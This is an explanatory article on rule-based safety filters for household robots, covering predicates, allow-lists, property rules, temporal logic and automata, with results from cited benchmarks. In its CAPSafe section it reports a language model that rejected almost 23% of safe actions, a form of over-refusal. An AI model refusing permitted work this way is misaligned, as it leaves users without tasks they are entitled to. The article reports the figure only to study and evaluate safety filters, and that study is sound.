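# Rule-based safety filters for robots and their limits in scenes with many objects

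## What a rule-based safety filter does

A rule-based safety filter is a program that checks a robot's next action against rules people wrote in advance, and blocks or changes any action that would break one. Engineers want this check because newer robots take instructions in ordinary language, and the model that turns those instructions into movements can go wrong in ways nobody programmed. Researchers disagree about whether written rules can work in a home, where the danger often depends on which objects are next to each other.

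### Where the filter sits

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "generalist robot" for a machine that takes in a task instruction and sensor readings (sight, touch, the position of its own joints) and acts on the world. It works in a loop. A person gives an instruction, and a camera supplies an image of the scene. A model or program called the planner uses both to choose the robot's next action, such as "pick up the mug". A controller converts that action into joint movements, and the motors carry them out. Then the camera supplies a new image and the planner chooses again.

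In many current robots, the planner is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and outputs text. The model need not have been built for robots. OpenAI designed Astra as a language model, but according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, it can control a robotic arm using video from the arm's point of view, and can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge that way.

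The safety filter sits between the planner and the motors. It receives the proposed action and a description of the scene, then passes the action, blocks it or substitutes a safer one. The filter does not depend on how the planner chose the action, so the same filter can in principle work with different planners. Digit 5, a warehouse humanoid that the American company Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, has a roughly similar check. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* describes a separate safety controller that triggers a response, such as stopping or sitting down, when a person gets too close. A filter for a home robot has to account for objects as well as people.

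### What it can check

Suppose a desk holds a mug of water, a switched-on laptop, a houseplant and some papers. Someone tells the robot to pour the water onto the plant.

A filter can check a single action. Just before the robot pours, for example, the filter tests whether pouring in the current situation would break a rule. It can also check a sequence of actions against temporal rules, which are rules about order or timing. Such a rule might require the robot to move the papers before it pours and to set the mug down upright afterwards. A plan with a missing or late step could break this rule even if each of its steps is harmless on its own.

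A filter can also check the motion itself. "Pick up the mug" and "pour onto the plant" may both be acceptable as named actions, but the arm may still swing a full mug across the keyboard between them. A motion check repeatedly compares positions, speeds and tilt with limits during the movement. It is the only check available for some robots, because certain newer models produce motor commands directly, without named actions that a rule could refer to.

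A filter's options for handling a violation depend on when it checks. If it checks before a robot starts pouring water from a mug, it can refuse the action. If it checks midway through, freezing the arm would leave the mug tilted and the water running, so a filter that can only stop the arm would make things worse.

### Facts, rules and errors

Rules need facts about the scene, and they get them as predicates. A predicate is a yes-or-no test, such as "the laptop is switched on" or "the mug is above the laptop". With a few of them, someone could write this rule for the desk:

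`block pour(x) if holds_liquid(x) and above(x, y) and electronic(y) and switched_on(y)`

The letters x and y stand for any objects. Grounding means deciding from sensor data which real objects a predicate applies to and whether it holds. For the desk, this means finding the mug and the laptop in the image and detecting that the mug has water in it. It also means judging whether the mug is above the keyboard or only looks that way from the camera's angle, and recognising that a laptop with a dark screen may be asleep and still powered.

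*HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls it a contextual risk when the surroundings make an ordinary instruction dangerous. Its example is heating food in a microwave, which is hazardous when the container is metal and fine when it is ceramic. The paper distinguishes such cases from openly destructive commands like "shatter the window", which are fairly easy to catch because the wording makes the intent clear. A filter that reads only the instruction cannot tell a dangerous scene from a safe one.

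Sinha and colleagues make a related distinction between physical and semantic safety. Physical safety means keeping the robot and its environment out of unsafe physical states, such as collisions, falls or excessive force. Semantic safety means following common-sense constraints that depend on what things are and what they are for, such as not leaving a blanket on a space heater or not serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. The laptop example is mostly about semantic safety, because water can ruin the laptop even if the arm touches nothing and keeps every force within its limits. But Sinha and colleagues treat the two as ends of a spectrum, and the laptop example supports this. Once somebody has decided that a tilted mug must stay out of the space above the laptop, the semantic constraint becomes a geometric one that a motion check can enforce.

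A filter can make two kinds of error. A miss is an unsafe action that it allows, for instance when it mistakes the sleeping laptop for one that is off. A false alarm is a safe action that it blocks, for instance when it stops the robot from tipping an empty mug because it wrongly detects water. A filter could eliminate misses by blocking every action, or false alarms by allowing every action, so neither error rate means much on its own.

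Coverage is the share of real hazards that a set of rules detects. Suppose the desk has three hazards: water on the laptop, water on the papers, and an overfilled pot that drains across the desktop. The rule above applies only to the laptop, so its coverage is one third. A better camera would not protect the papers, because no rule covers paper. A filter can miss a hazard because it lacks a rule or because it misreads the scene, and fixing one problem does not fix the other. Nobody has a full list of the hazards in a real home, so a test can measure coverage only against the hazards its designers thought of.

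### Why people want written rules

An inspector who knows nothing about neural networks can read the written rules before the robot enters a house and check whether any are missing. After an accident, investigators can use a log of predicates and verdicts to tell whether the relevant rule was absent or was present but received false facts. The filter gives the same verdict for the same facts, however the user phrased the request.

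An AI planner doesn't behave as consistently as a rule-based filter. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, traditional welding and loading robots are "deterministic", meaning they follow fixed rules to a constant result, while humanoids that run on AI are "probabilistic" and work on statistical likelihood. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day, and so makes 100 mistakes a day. Most of those would presumably be merely clumsy. A fixed check outside the planner is attractive because it could stop the few dangerous ones without relying on a second model's judgement.

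This argument is sound for the filter's verdict but weaker for the facts behind it. In a home, the filter will usually rely on a learned model to detect from a camera image that the laptop is on, and that model makes some errors. The filter applies its rules exactly to whatever description it receives, so a wrong description can produce a wrong verdict.

Very coarse rules avoid most of this trouble. One robot that has them is NEO, a humanoid for the home that 1X is taking orders for. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that NEO will start out with cooking blocked altogether, and that owners can mark rooms it may not enter. Restrictions like these need hardly any perception beyond knowing where the robot is and what task it has. They also make the robot less useful, since it can't clean a bathroom that its owner has closed off. A finer rule would let the robot in and forbid particular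 actions there, but that requires predicates.

### From the cage to the home

Industry has mostly made robots safe by keeping people away from them. Earlier versions of Agility's humanoid Digit had to work behind physical barriers, and Digit 5 is the first designed to work without them, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, says in the article that the route into the home is through industry. Sales are still modest. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports that the International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in 2025. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 shipments for 2026. Many of the robots shipped are not used for ordinary work. Entertainment,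 data collection and research accounted for more than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026, according to the research firm Counterpoint, quoted by Hindustan Times.

Some robots are already in homes. In September 2026, Figure said its humanoids had completed 56% of their trials at chores such as folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had not trained in, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. 1X plans to deliver NEO with basic autonomy and let owners book remote supervision by a person for harder jobs. Tau Robotics already sends humanoids to clean apartments in San Francisco, but a trained operator controls each one remotely, according to ekriti.gr's *Ανθρωποειδή ρομπότ καθαρίζουν σπίτια με 26 ευρώ την ώρα*. For now, a person is often there to notice that the mug is over the laptop. As operators withdraw, the planner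 and any safety filter that checks its actions will have to detect such hazards.

Safety standards for these machines are unfinished, and the one most focused on humanoids does not cover homes. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active balancing to stay stable, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It was a committee draft in June 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reports that it was still under committee review when Digit 5 appeared in September, with a vote by 89 member countries to follow. Mint gives mid-2028 as the expected publication date.

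Household robots come under a different document, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a revision of the 2014 standard ISO 13482 that had reached the approval phase as a final draft by June 2026. ISO's summary emphasises physical contact between robots and people, which the mug on the desk does not involve. The revision also sets no limits and proposes no testing methods, which the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee criticises in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). In China, a draft guideline of August 2026 calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, with safety governance among the subjects, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). None of these documents gives makers of home robots a settled list of the object combinations a filter must catch.

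### The claim that rules cannot scale

Rule-based safety filters, as Lu and colleagues describe them in a March 2026 paper, extract a text description of the objects in view and apply predefined logic to it. In object-dense scenes, most objects are irrelevant to the task, but any of them could make it unsafe. Lu and colleagues write that rule-based methods there "face a combinatorial explosion of contextual risks", so it becomes impractical to extract the objects in detail and write all the predicates by hand. They instead propose a vision-language model (VLM) that judges the camera image directly.

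The remark motivates a competing method, which is a reason to check it carefully. But Sinha and colleagues, whose paper surveys robot safety as a whole, also call it "infeasible" to enumerate the long tail of semantic constraints.

That phrase contains several claims, and some could be true while others are false. One is that as objects are added to the desk, the number of combinations of action, object and relation grows faster than the number of objects. Another is that people would have to write rules or predicates to match all those combinations. The second claim does not follow from the first, because one rule can cover many combinations. The rule about liquids and powered electronics already applies to every mug, vase and kettle in the house and to every laptop, though it does not protect the papers. At this point, it is an open question how much a few general rules can cover before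 they need too many exceptions.

If a filter cannot extract reliable, detailed facts from a cluttered image, it will fail even with a perfect set of rules. Only tests can show whether rule-based filters miss a large share of hazards in crowded scenes. The huge number of possible object combinations does not establish a miss rate, because most combinations on a desk are harmless (a mug beside a plant, papers under a laptop).

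Vision-language models (VLMs), the alternative to written rules, also make mistakes in cluttered scenes. Lu and colleagues report that VLMs acting as safety checkers overlook small cues in crowded scenes, such as metal cutlery on a plate, or flag any microwave as dangerous regardless of what is inside. So even if written rules do badly on a crowded desk, a separate comparison is needed to show that a VLM does better on the same desk.

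## Rules that stop a single action

The simplest safety rules determine whether a robot may carry out a single proposed action. To write such a rule, someone identifies a hazard, describes it in a sentence, turns the sentence into a condition that a program can test, and chooses what the robot should do when the condition holds. In the desk example, the hazard is water in the laptop, and the sentence is "don't pour liquid onto electronics that are switched on". The predicates after "if" are the condition, and the response is to block the action.

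### Where the hazards come from

Some rules start from an accident. In July 1984, a robot at an American die-casting plant pinned an operator against a steel post, and he died five days later. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-Related Fatality Involving a U.S. Manufacturing Plant Employee*, describe this as the first publicly documented robot death in the United States. The plant had installed this "safety pole" to contain the arm if it moved erratically, but nobody had noticed that the back of the robot could trap a person against the pole. The robot stalled when it hit the man but kept pressing on his chest because it was still driving along its programmed path. One remedy the investigators suggest is software that reverses the robot when it meets an obstruction. Such a rule has a condition, the obstruction, and a response, reversing, which matters here because only stopping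 the arm could have left the man pinned.

People writing safety rules could draw on records of household accidents. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) built a test for AI models from a US database that collects about 500,000 injury reports a year from around 100 hospital emergency departments. Each report includes a short narrative, such as a three-year-old found with a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The database covers injuries to people, so it omits property damage that rules might also need to prevent, such as a ruined laptop.

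Rules can also come from safety standards. Jindal and colleagues took inspiration from standards for industrial robots, including ISO 10218. According to The Robot Report, the latest revision of ISO 10218 also incorporates the requirements for robots that work alongside people. One of the constraints Jindal and colleagues use describes a robot that can carry 10 kg per arm, must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg, and cannot lift more. Such a constraint is easy to turn into a condition because it already contains the numbers, but it covers the robot's own limits and does not account for what is next to the object.

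Engineers can also look for hazards before anything goes wrong. Jérémie Guiochet's *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) describes a method in which analysts draw a diagram of each task and apply guide words such as "no" or "other than" to every element. Masson's *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (2019) applies this method to a robot that drives along airport runways at night and measures the brightness of the lamps. Applying "other than" to the element "the operator loads the map" produced "the operator loads the wrong map", an error that could send the robot into a prohibited zone.

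The analysis identified 1,623 possible deviations. Of these, 97 had harmful consequences, which were grouped into ten serious hazards. The robot's safety monitor covered only four of the ten, because a hazard can become a rule only if the robot can detect it in advance and respond to it. For example, the control tower remained responsible for making sure that a runway was closed to planes.

The method depends on expert judgement, as Guiochet acknowledges, and on knowing the task in advance. The diagrams for the airport robot contained 47 messages. Engineers cannot draw equivalent diagrams for a home robot, because it takes whatever instruction its owner thinks of, in a room the engineers have never seen.

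### Safety rules before language models

Separate safety checks are about as old as the concern over robot accidents. The month before the die-casting accident, *Watchdog Safety Computer Design and Implementation* (Kilmer, Mccain and colleagues, 1984) presented an auxiliary computer that checked the operations of an industrial robot in a machining workstation to protect the equipment. Later researchers built similar devices under names such as "safety bag" and "guardian agent". Masson mentions a museum-style tour-guide robot that ran for five months with a monitor on separate hardware, alongside other safety mechanisms.

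By 2014 researchers were designing languages just for such rules. *Towards Rule-Based Dynamic Safety Monitoring for Mobile Robots*, by Adam, Larsen and colleagues, gives the example of a faulty wheel. If the software commands a wheel to move faster than 2 cm per second but the wheel's rotation sensor reports no movement for 0.4 seconds, the wheel counts as erratic. If that lasts for another second, the robot stops. The fastest possible reaction is therefore 1.4 seconds. When the researchers disconnected a sensor on a real robot, the stop command came after about two seconds on average.

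The rules for the two test robots came from a risk assessment for commercial robots that cut grass and feed mink. One test robot needed nine rules and the other needed four. Each rule concerned the robot's own sensors, speed or processor load, or the area it was allowed to enter. None depended on what kind of object was nearby, which helps explain why the lists were so short.

The journal version, *Rule-based Dynamic Safety Monitoring for Mobile Robots* (2016), emphasizes certification more. If the safety rules are separate from the main program and easy to read, an assessor has less to examine. A related language, DeROS, stops the robot whenever it breaks a rule. *ROSSMARie* extends DeROS so that the robot can recover and resume its task without human help.

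Most early rules were ad hoc, according to *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, a summary by LAAS-CNRS, the French laboratory where Masson worked. Many monitors could do little except cut the power permanently. *SMOF* (Machin, Guiochet and colleagues, 2018) describes the laboratory's alternative, a framework that computes the rules. Engineers first restate each hazard as an invariant, a condition that must always hold. The program then finds the warning states, from which the robot could break the invariant in one step, and searches for a response to each. A set of rules passes only if it prevents every violation and still lets the robot reach all the other states. The second requirement, called permissiveness, rules out preventing violations by never letting the robot move.

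A factory robot from the German company KUKA must not drive above a certain speed while its arm is extended. Braking whenever the robot approaches that speed is safe, but then it can never drive fast, even with its arm folded. The engineers had to add a second response, so that the robot brakes if its arm is out and locks the folded arm if it is driving fast.

The airport robot faced a problem closer to that of a crowded room. It had to avoid collisions while driving right beside the lamps, so a lamp was both an obstacle and the object of its task. With a single obstacle, the program found 16 warning states. When Masson allowed several obstacles at once, in five zones around the robot, the number rose to 94. A full search then took too long, and a faster one found no solution.

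Masson wrote the rule by hand. The robot stops if a tall obstacle enters any zone, and limits its right turns if a low obstacle, such as a lamp, is in either of two zones. A model checker, a program that examines every state the model can reach, confirmed that the rule was safe and permissive. The number of dangerous situations had grown almost sixfold, yet the rule still fitted in two lines. This is some evidence against the claim that more combinations always require more rules, although five zones and two kinds of obstacle are much simpler than a kitchen.

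Rules can also conflict. Masson gives the example of a car that must brake when it is too close to the car in front and speed up when the car behind is too close. Each rule is sensible alone, but in a tight queue they contradict each other. Anyone who adds a rule therefore has to check it against the existing ones.

### AgentSpec

AgentSpec brings this approach to agents whose planner is a language model. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, apply it to programs that write code, self-driving cars and simulated household robots. Each rule has three main parts. The trigger is the event that makes the filter consult the rule. It can be a proposed action, a change in the scene or the end of the task. The check lists one or more predicates, and the enforcement says what happens if they hold. This is the rule for pouring:

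```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and "wettable" means that the robot is allowed to wet the object. So the rule stops the robot if it is about to pour onto something it isn't allowed to wet.

Formally, a rule *r* consists of a triggering event η, a set of predicates *P* and a sequence of responses *E*. Let *u* be the user's instruction and τᵢ the record of states and actions up to step *i*. The definition of a violation is then:

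`r is violated at step i if η occurs and p(u, τᵢ) is true for every p in P`

The predicates describe the dangerous situation, and all of them must be true before the filter intervenes. Expressing "or" requires a second rule or a single predicate that contains the alternatives. If a rule has no predicates, its condition always holds and the response follows every time the event occurs, which is how to ban an action completely.

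AgentSpec has four responses:

- `stop` ends the whole task.
- `user_inspection` asks a person whether to go ahead.
- `llm_self_examine` tells the language model that it has broken a rule and has it plan a corrective action.
- `invoke_action` runs an action that the rule's author chose in advance, such as setting the mug down.

These responses differ in how predictable they are. Stopping the action or running a preset one has a fixed result. With self-examination, a fixed rule detects the hazard, but a language model generates the response. Asking the user works only if someone who understands the danger is present. Wang and colleagues give the example of a bank transfer, where the agent must ask the user for confirmation if the recipient isn't a verified family member.

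In one household test, a robot is told to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The planner produces five steps: find the mug, fill it, pick it up, find the laptop, and pour. The pouring rule applies only to the last step. Before that step, the rule's predicate checks whether the target is missing from a stored list of objects the robot may pour onto, such as houseplants. The laptop isn't on the list, so the predicate is true and the task ends before the robot tips the mug.

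The rule's five lines are easy to read, but they leave out the most important information: which objects count as wettable. An inspector has to open the program code behind the predicate to find out. Wang and colleagues first wrote their rules by hand from the risk descriptions in their test collections. With those rules in place, none of the hazardous household tasks in the tests went through.

### Allow-lists and block-lists

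The pouring rule uses an allow-list, so the robot may pour only onto things on the list. A block-list permits everything except what is on it. The desk rule works like a block-list, since it forbids pouring onto switched-on electronics but allows pouring onto anything else, including the papers. AgentSpec can express both kinds of list. For throwing, Wang and colleagues suggest a predicate that tests whether the object is fragile, and a list of fragile objects would be a block-list.

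The difference shows when, for example, the owner buys an e-reader and a water bowl for the dog, and nobody updates the lists.

| New object | Allow-list | Block-list |
|---|---|---|
| E-reader | Blocks pouring (correct) | Permits pouring (miss) |
| Dog's water bowl | Blocks pouring (false alarm) | Permits pouring (correct) |

The owner will quickly notice the false alarm, because the dog has no water, and can add the bowl to the list. The owner may not notice the miss until the e-reader is wet. This is a good reason to prefer an allow-list for actions that can do serious damage. Replacing `stop` with `user_inspection` also helps, because the robot then responds to a false alarm by asking the user instead of stopping.

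Allow-lists suit pouring because people pour onto or into few kinds of things, mostly plants, sinks and containers. They work much less well for picking things up. An owner might want the robot to pick up almost anything in the home, so the list would be enormous, and the robot would keep stopping at objects nobody had thought to include. A block-list of knives, medicines and hot pans would be shorter, but it would miss any dangerous object its author forgot.

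An allow-list can miss hazards too. If the houseplant is an approved target, the robot could water it with wine from the mug, or pour into a pot that is already full and next to the laptop. The predicate tests the target but not its surroundings, which is a serious weakness in a scene with many objects. The rule needs further conditions on the liquid, the state of the pot and what is next to it, because a longer list of objects would not prevent these errors.

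### Rules about properties

A property-level rule applies to every object of a certain kind or in a certain state, so its author doesn't have to name each one. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) defines 41 hazard causes this way for a simulated household robot with 13 actions. The causes fall into five categories: fire, electric, object damage, injury, and hygiene. Examples include covering a lit candle with cloth, putting metal in a microwave, leaving a knife on a chair, and serving food on a dirty plate.

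Each cause combines an action with categories of objects and the properties that make the action dangerous. Wiping a stove burner with a cloth is fine when the burner is cold, for instance, and hazardous when it is hot. In the notation used for the desk, that becomes:

`block wipe(x, y) if stove_burner(x) and cloth(y) and hot(x)`

With property-level rules, once a person or model classifies a new e-reader as an electronic device, all the rules about devices apply to it. Nobody has to add it to separate lists for pouring, the sink and the fridge. But if the classification is missing or wrong, all those rules fail. Property-level rules also still work like a block-list, because they allow any combination that no rule describes.

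The desk rule applies only to a laptop that is switched on, so it would let the robot pour water into one that is off, which could also ruin it. CAPSafe's rule against pouring liquid on an appliance avoids this mistake because it checks whether the container holds liquid, but not whether the appliance is on. Removing the switched-on predicate from the desk rule makes it safer and easier to run, since the filter no longer has to work out whether a dark screen means the laptop is asleep.

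The papers remain unprotected. CAPSafe's scenes include newspapers and books, but none of its 41 causes covers pouring liquid on them. None covers the overfilled plant pot either, so CAPSafe's rules cover one of the three hazards on the desk, the same as the original rule. The papers, at least, would be easy to protect with one more rule about pouring liquid on paper, since the scene descriptions already record what objects are made of, but somebody has to think of the hazard first.

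Relations between objects are harder to write compactly. Six of the 41 causes concern metal in a microwave. Three cover putting the metal in and three cover switching the microwave on, with separate versions for metal inside another object, such as a spoon in a bowl. A predicate meaning "inside at any depth" could reduce the six to two.

Farag and colleagues chose their hazards through earlier research, brainstorming and discussion with language models. They acknowledge that the list may omit rare hazards. They graded the severity of each cause by averaging scores from two language models. Cloth over a lit candle counts as severe, liquid on an appliance as high, and alcohol on a plant as low. When three people compared 30 pairs of hazards, their majority judgement agreed with the grades in 93.3% of cases. CAPSafe uses the grades only for analysis, but a filter could use them to choose a response.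 For example, it could stop the robot from putting cloth over the candle but only ask about pouring alcohol on the plant.

CAPSafe is a benchmark for language models, so it uses its rules to generate and mark test cases. The researchers edited the properties of objects in 181 simulated home scenes to make a given action safe or dangerous. This produced 732,370 pairs of an action and a scene, from which they selected 1,000. Getting this many pairs from 41 causes shows that a general rule can cover many specific cases. But the researchers generated every case from the rules, so the total doesn't show how much of a real home the rules cover.

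They then tested nine language models, giving each a written description of the scene so that vision errors couldn't affect the results. The best model on single actions, Qwen3-32B, judged 92.6% of them correctly. Gemini 3 Pro caught 99.2% of the unsafe actions but also rejected almost 23% of the safe ones. Planning whole tasks was harder. The scenes had an average of 96 objects and 12 potential hazards, and Gemini 3 Pro completed 78% of the tasks safely, while every other model stayed below 65%. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The results don't show whether rules beat language models, because a program that applied the 41 causes to the same descriptions would score perfectly by construction.

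Six of the 41 causes concern what the robot leaves behind when it finishes, such as a stove that is still on or an open fridge. These do not work as single-action rules, so CAPSafe checks for them only after the last step. A filter that blocked switching on the stove, for example, would prevent the robot from boiling a potato.

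## Rules about the order of actions

When a robot boils a potato and leaves the stove on, no single action is wrong. The hazard is a missing step.

Steps that are harmless on their own can be hazardous in the wrong order. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that puts an apple on a stained plate and then wipes the plate. A check of the final scene would miss that the apple touched the dirt. The benchmark contains 388 risks in 161 simulated household scenarios. The robot must deal with 24.2% of the risks before a risky step, as with the stained plate, and with the other 75.8% after one.

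The vision-language models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, completed fewer than 40% of the tasks safely. InternVL3-78B took 81.8% of the precautions required after a risky step but only 18.3% of those required before one. A safety filter could help most with precautions required before a risky step, because it can block the step until the robot has taken them.

### Linear temporal logic

To enforce an order, a filter needs a precise way to write it down. Most researchers use linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It treats a robot's run as a sequence of moments, each with a list of the predicates that are true at that moment. Three operators do most of the work:

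- `always p` means that p is true at every moment from now on.
- `eventually p` means that p is true now or at some later moment.
- `p until q` means that q becomes true at some moment, and p is true at every moment before that.

Papers usually shorten these to G, F and U. In robotics, "always" typically expresses safety and "eventually" expresses reaching a goal, according to *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026). The stove rule needs both. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, write it in this form, where the arrow means "if, then":

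`always (on(stove) → eventually off(stove))`

On the desk from the earlier example, the robot should move the papers before it pours:

`(not pouring(mug)) until moved(papers)`

If the robot pours first and moves the papers afterwards, it breaks the rule when it pours. But this formula is slightly too strict, because "until" requires the papers to move at some point. A robot that never pours and leaves the papers alone therefore also breaks the rule. A variant called "weak until" removes that requirement.

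A filter can enforce the paper rule by blocking the pour. The stove rule is harder to enforce because the robot could always switch the stove off later, so it can't break the rule while the task continues. The filter can only prevent the robot from finishing the task with the stove on, so a robot that cleans the house for six hours with the stove on still complies. A limit such as "off within ten minutes" requires extending the logic to measure time. Zhan and colleagues leave such rules out because current household simulators don't keep time accurately enough. Combining the stove rule with AgentSpec's `stop` response is also risky, since ending the task over some other violation could leave the stove on.

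### The Safety Chip

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, September 2023) presented an early filter of this kind for robots whose planner is a language model. A person writes a rule in English, such as "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge". GPT-4 picks out the objects, matches them to a list of known ones, and translates the sentence into a formula. An expert then checks that the formula matches the sentence.

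The check matters because the translation can be wrong. Even one of the sample translations that Yang and colleagues put in GPT-4's prompt appears to be reversed. The English sentence forbids going to B before picking up A, but the formula forbids picking up A before going to B.

Yang and colleagues rely on a finding that people read LTL more accurately than they write it. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) gave students and researchers short translation exercises. The researchers got 28% of the answers wrong when they wrote formulas and 15% wrong when they explained formulas in English. The two later groups of students got 47% wrong when writing and 23% to 24% wrong when reading. About half of the larger group confused "until" with "weak until". Greenman and colleagues had selected questions that tend to expose misunderstandings, so the error rate on ordinary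 household rules may be lower, but a single expert's approval is still weak evidence that a formula is correct.

After the check, the program joins all the formulas with "and" and converts the result into an automaton. An automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as the predicates change. For the paper rule alone, it has three states:

- Waiting: the robot has neither poured nor moved the papers.
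- Satisfied: the robot has moved the papers and may now pour.
- Violated: the robot poured first, and nothing it does later can undo that.

Before each action, the filter works out how the predicates would change and which state the automaton would enter. It blocks the action if no continuation from that state could satisfy the rules. When the planner proposes to finish, the rules must already be satisfied. After a violation, a language model receives the rules, the blocked action and the changes in the predicates, and writes an explanation. The planner reads the explanation and tries again. The language model is not used to decide whether to block the action.

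In one test, a robot had to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten rules. The planner first proposed walking to the bedside table, where the book was, but the filter blocked this because the robot had to visit the bookshelf first. The filter later blocked picking up the book because the coffee machine was off. When the planner tried to finish, the filter blocked it because the robot still had to put the mail on the office table and go to the television. The filter blocked it from finishing again because the robot had passed through the hallway and so had to visit a statue.

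These rules are mostly arbitrary. For example, a coffee machine has nothing to do with the safety of picking up a book. The experiments test whether a robot can obey its rules, but provide no evidence that the rules cover the hazards in a home.

### What the experiments measured

Yang and colleagues tested planners on 20 tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator, and applied one to five rules to each task. In one set of tests, the rules only limited how the robot moved among four rooms, such as which room it had to enter first or how many times it could enter a room. In the other set, some rules also covered objects, such as requiring the robot to close the fridge after opening it. All the planners used a June 2023 version of GPT-4.

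| Planner | Safe (rooms) | Completed (rooms) | Safe (objects) | Completed (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
| Rules in the prompt | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Safety Chip, checked formulas | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

The perfect safety score is unsurprising because a run counted as unsafe if it entered a state that the automaton ruled out, and the filter blocks exactly those states. The simulator also supplied the true location and state of every object, so the filter never worked from incorrect information. The completion rate is more informative because it shows that GPT-4 could nearly always find another way to do the task after the filter blocked an action. With unchecked formulas, the robot completed fewer tasks because some mistranslated rules hindered it.

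The researchers then tested the system on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, with two tasks and up to ten rules each. With checked formulas, the Safety Chip was safe in every run and completed the task in 98% of them. A planner with the rules in its prompt was safe in 75% of runs with fewer than five rules and in none with more than five. Code as Policies, a planner that writes a program for the whole task, fell from 70% to 40%. In three further tests the rules contradicted the task, and only the Safety Chip stopped without breaking a rule. A current language model would probably follow ten written rules far better than GPT-4 did in 2023, which would narrow the gap.

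Yang and colleagues write that their system "scales well with complex safety constraints". They increased the number of rules from one to five in simulation and up to ten on the robot, but did not vary the number of objects. The simulated homes had 105 objects on average, and Spot's room had 23 objects and landmarks. Most of the rules also named particular objects, such as a phone the robot must never pick up. The results therefore don't show how the filter would perform as the number of potentially dangerous objects in a room increases.

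### Later filters and monitors

Newer systems keep the automaton but change the components around it. *LogicGuard* (2025) uses automata to check a language model's actions in household tasks and in the video game Minecraft, and RoboGuard has a language model write such formulas. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026), the controller also uses the automaton to help choose actions, ranking candidate movements by how much progress each would make through it.

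*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses automata to evaluate robot models that output movements directly. One of its rules forbids a robot that has touched raw food from touching anything clean until it has sanitized. An ordinary automaton stays in its violated state, so it can detect only the first violation in a run. *SafeManip* pairs each rule with a formula that describes recovery, and it restarts the automaton when the robot has recovered. It can then count repeated violations and measure how long each one lasts.

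Language models still need outside help to follow rules about the order of actions. In *SafeMind* (2025), household agents had more trouble with temporal constraints than with factual or causal ones, partly because language models miscount steps. An agent with a monitor that checked its actions just before execution succeeded on 84.0% of the temporal constraints, compared with 92.5% overall. *RoboSafe* (2025) scores safety filters separately on long tasks and on single dangerous instructions.

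### One automaton or many

The Safety Chip merges all its rules into one automaton, while Huang and colleagues give each rule its own. This choice greatly affects the total number of states. Suppose a robot has ten independent rules of the form "not A until B", each about different predicates. Each rule needs three states (waiting, satisfied and violated), so ten separate automata have 30 states in total.

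A merged automaton has to track all ten rules at once. Until the robot breaks a rule, each rule is either waiting or satisfied, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. All violations can share one more state, because breaking any rule fails the run, so the total is 1,025 states. For n rules of this kind, the separate automata need 3n states in total and the merged one needs 2ⁿ + 1. With 20 rules, that is 60 states for the separate automata and 1,048,577 for the merged one.

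Merging the automata for two rules can reveal that an action would make the rules impossible to satisfy together. Suppose that after putting raw chicken on a plate, the robot must load the plate into the dishwasher. Another rule forbids it from loading the plate once it has started the dishwasher. The plate is still on the counter when the planner proposes starting the dishwasher. Separate automata would allow this action because it breaks neither rule. In the merged automaton, the action leads to a state from which the robot can't satisfy both rules, so the filter blocks it and the robot can load the plate first.

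*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example from a ticket office. A customer who has paid must eventually get a ticket, and a customer who cancels can't have one. If a customer pays and then cancels, the merged automaton detects the conflict immediately. The separate automata report a permanent violation only when the process ends without a ticket.

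A merged automaton can find only the conflicts that its formulas express. If the chicken rule required a clean plate without mentioning the dishwasher, the filter would allow the robot to start the dishwasher, because no formula would link it to the plate. Rules that share no predicates can't contradict each other logically, so merging them in the example with 1,025 states adds nearly a thousand states for no benefit. It makes more sense to merge only the rules that share predicates.

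Large merged automata can be hard to build in practice. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues tested several methods on 3,637 cases from business records, with many rules joined into one formula (*Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, 2026). With a limit of 180 seconds per case, the automaton method handled 2,621. Nearly all the failures happened while the program was still building the automaton.

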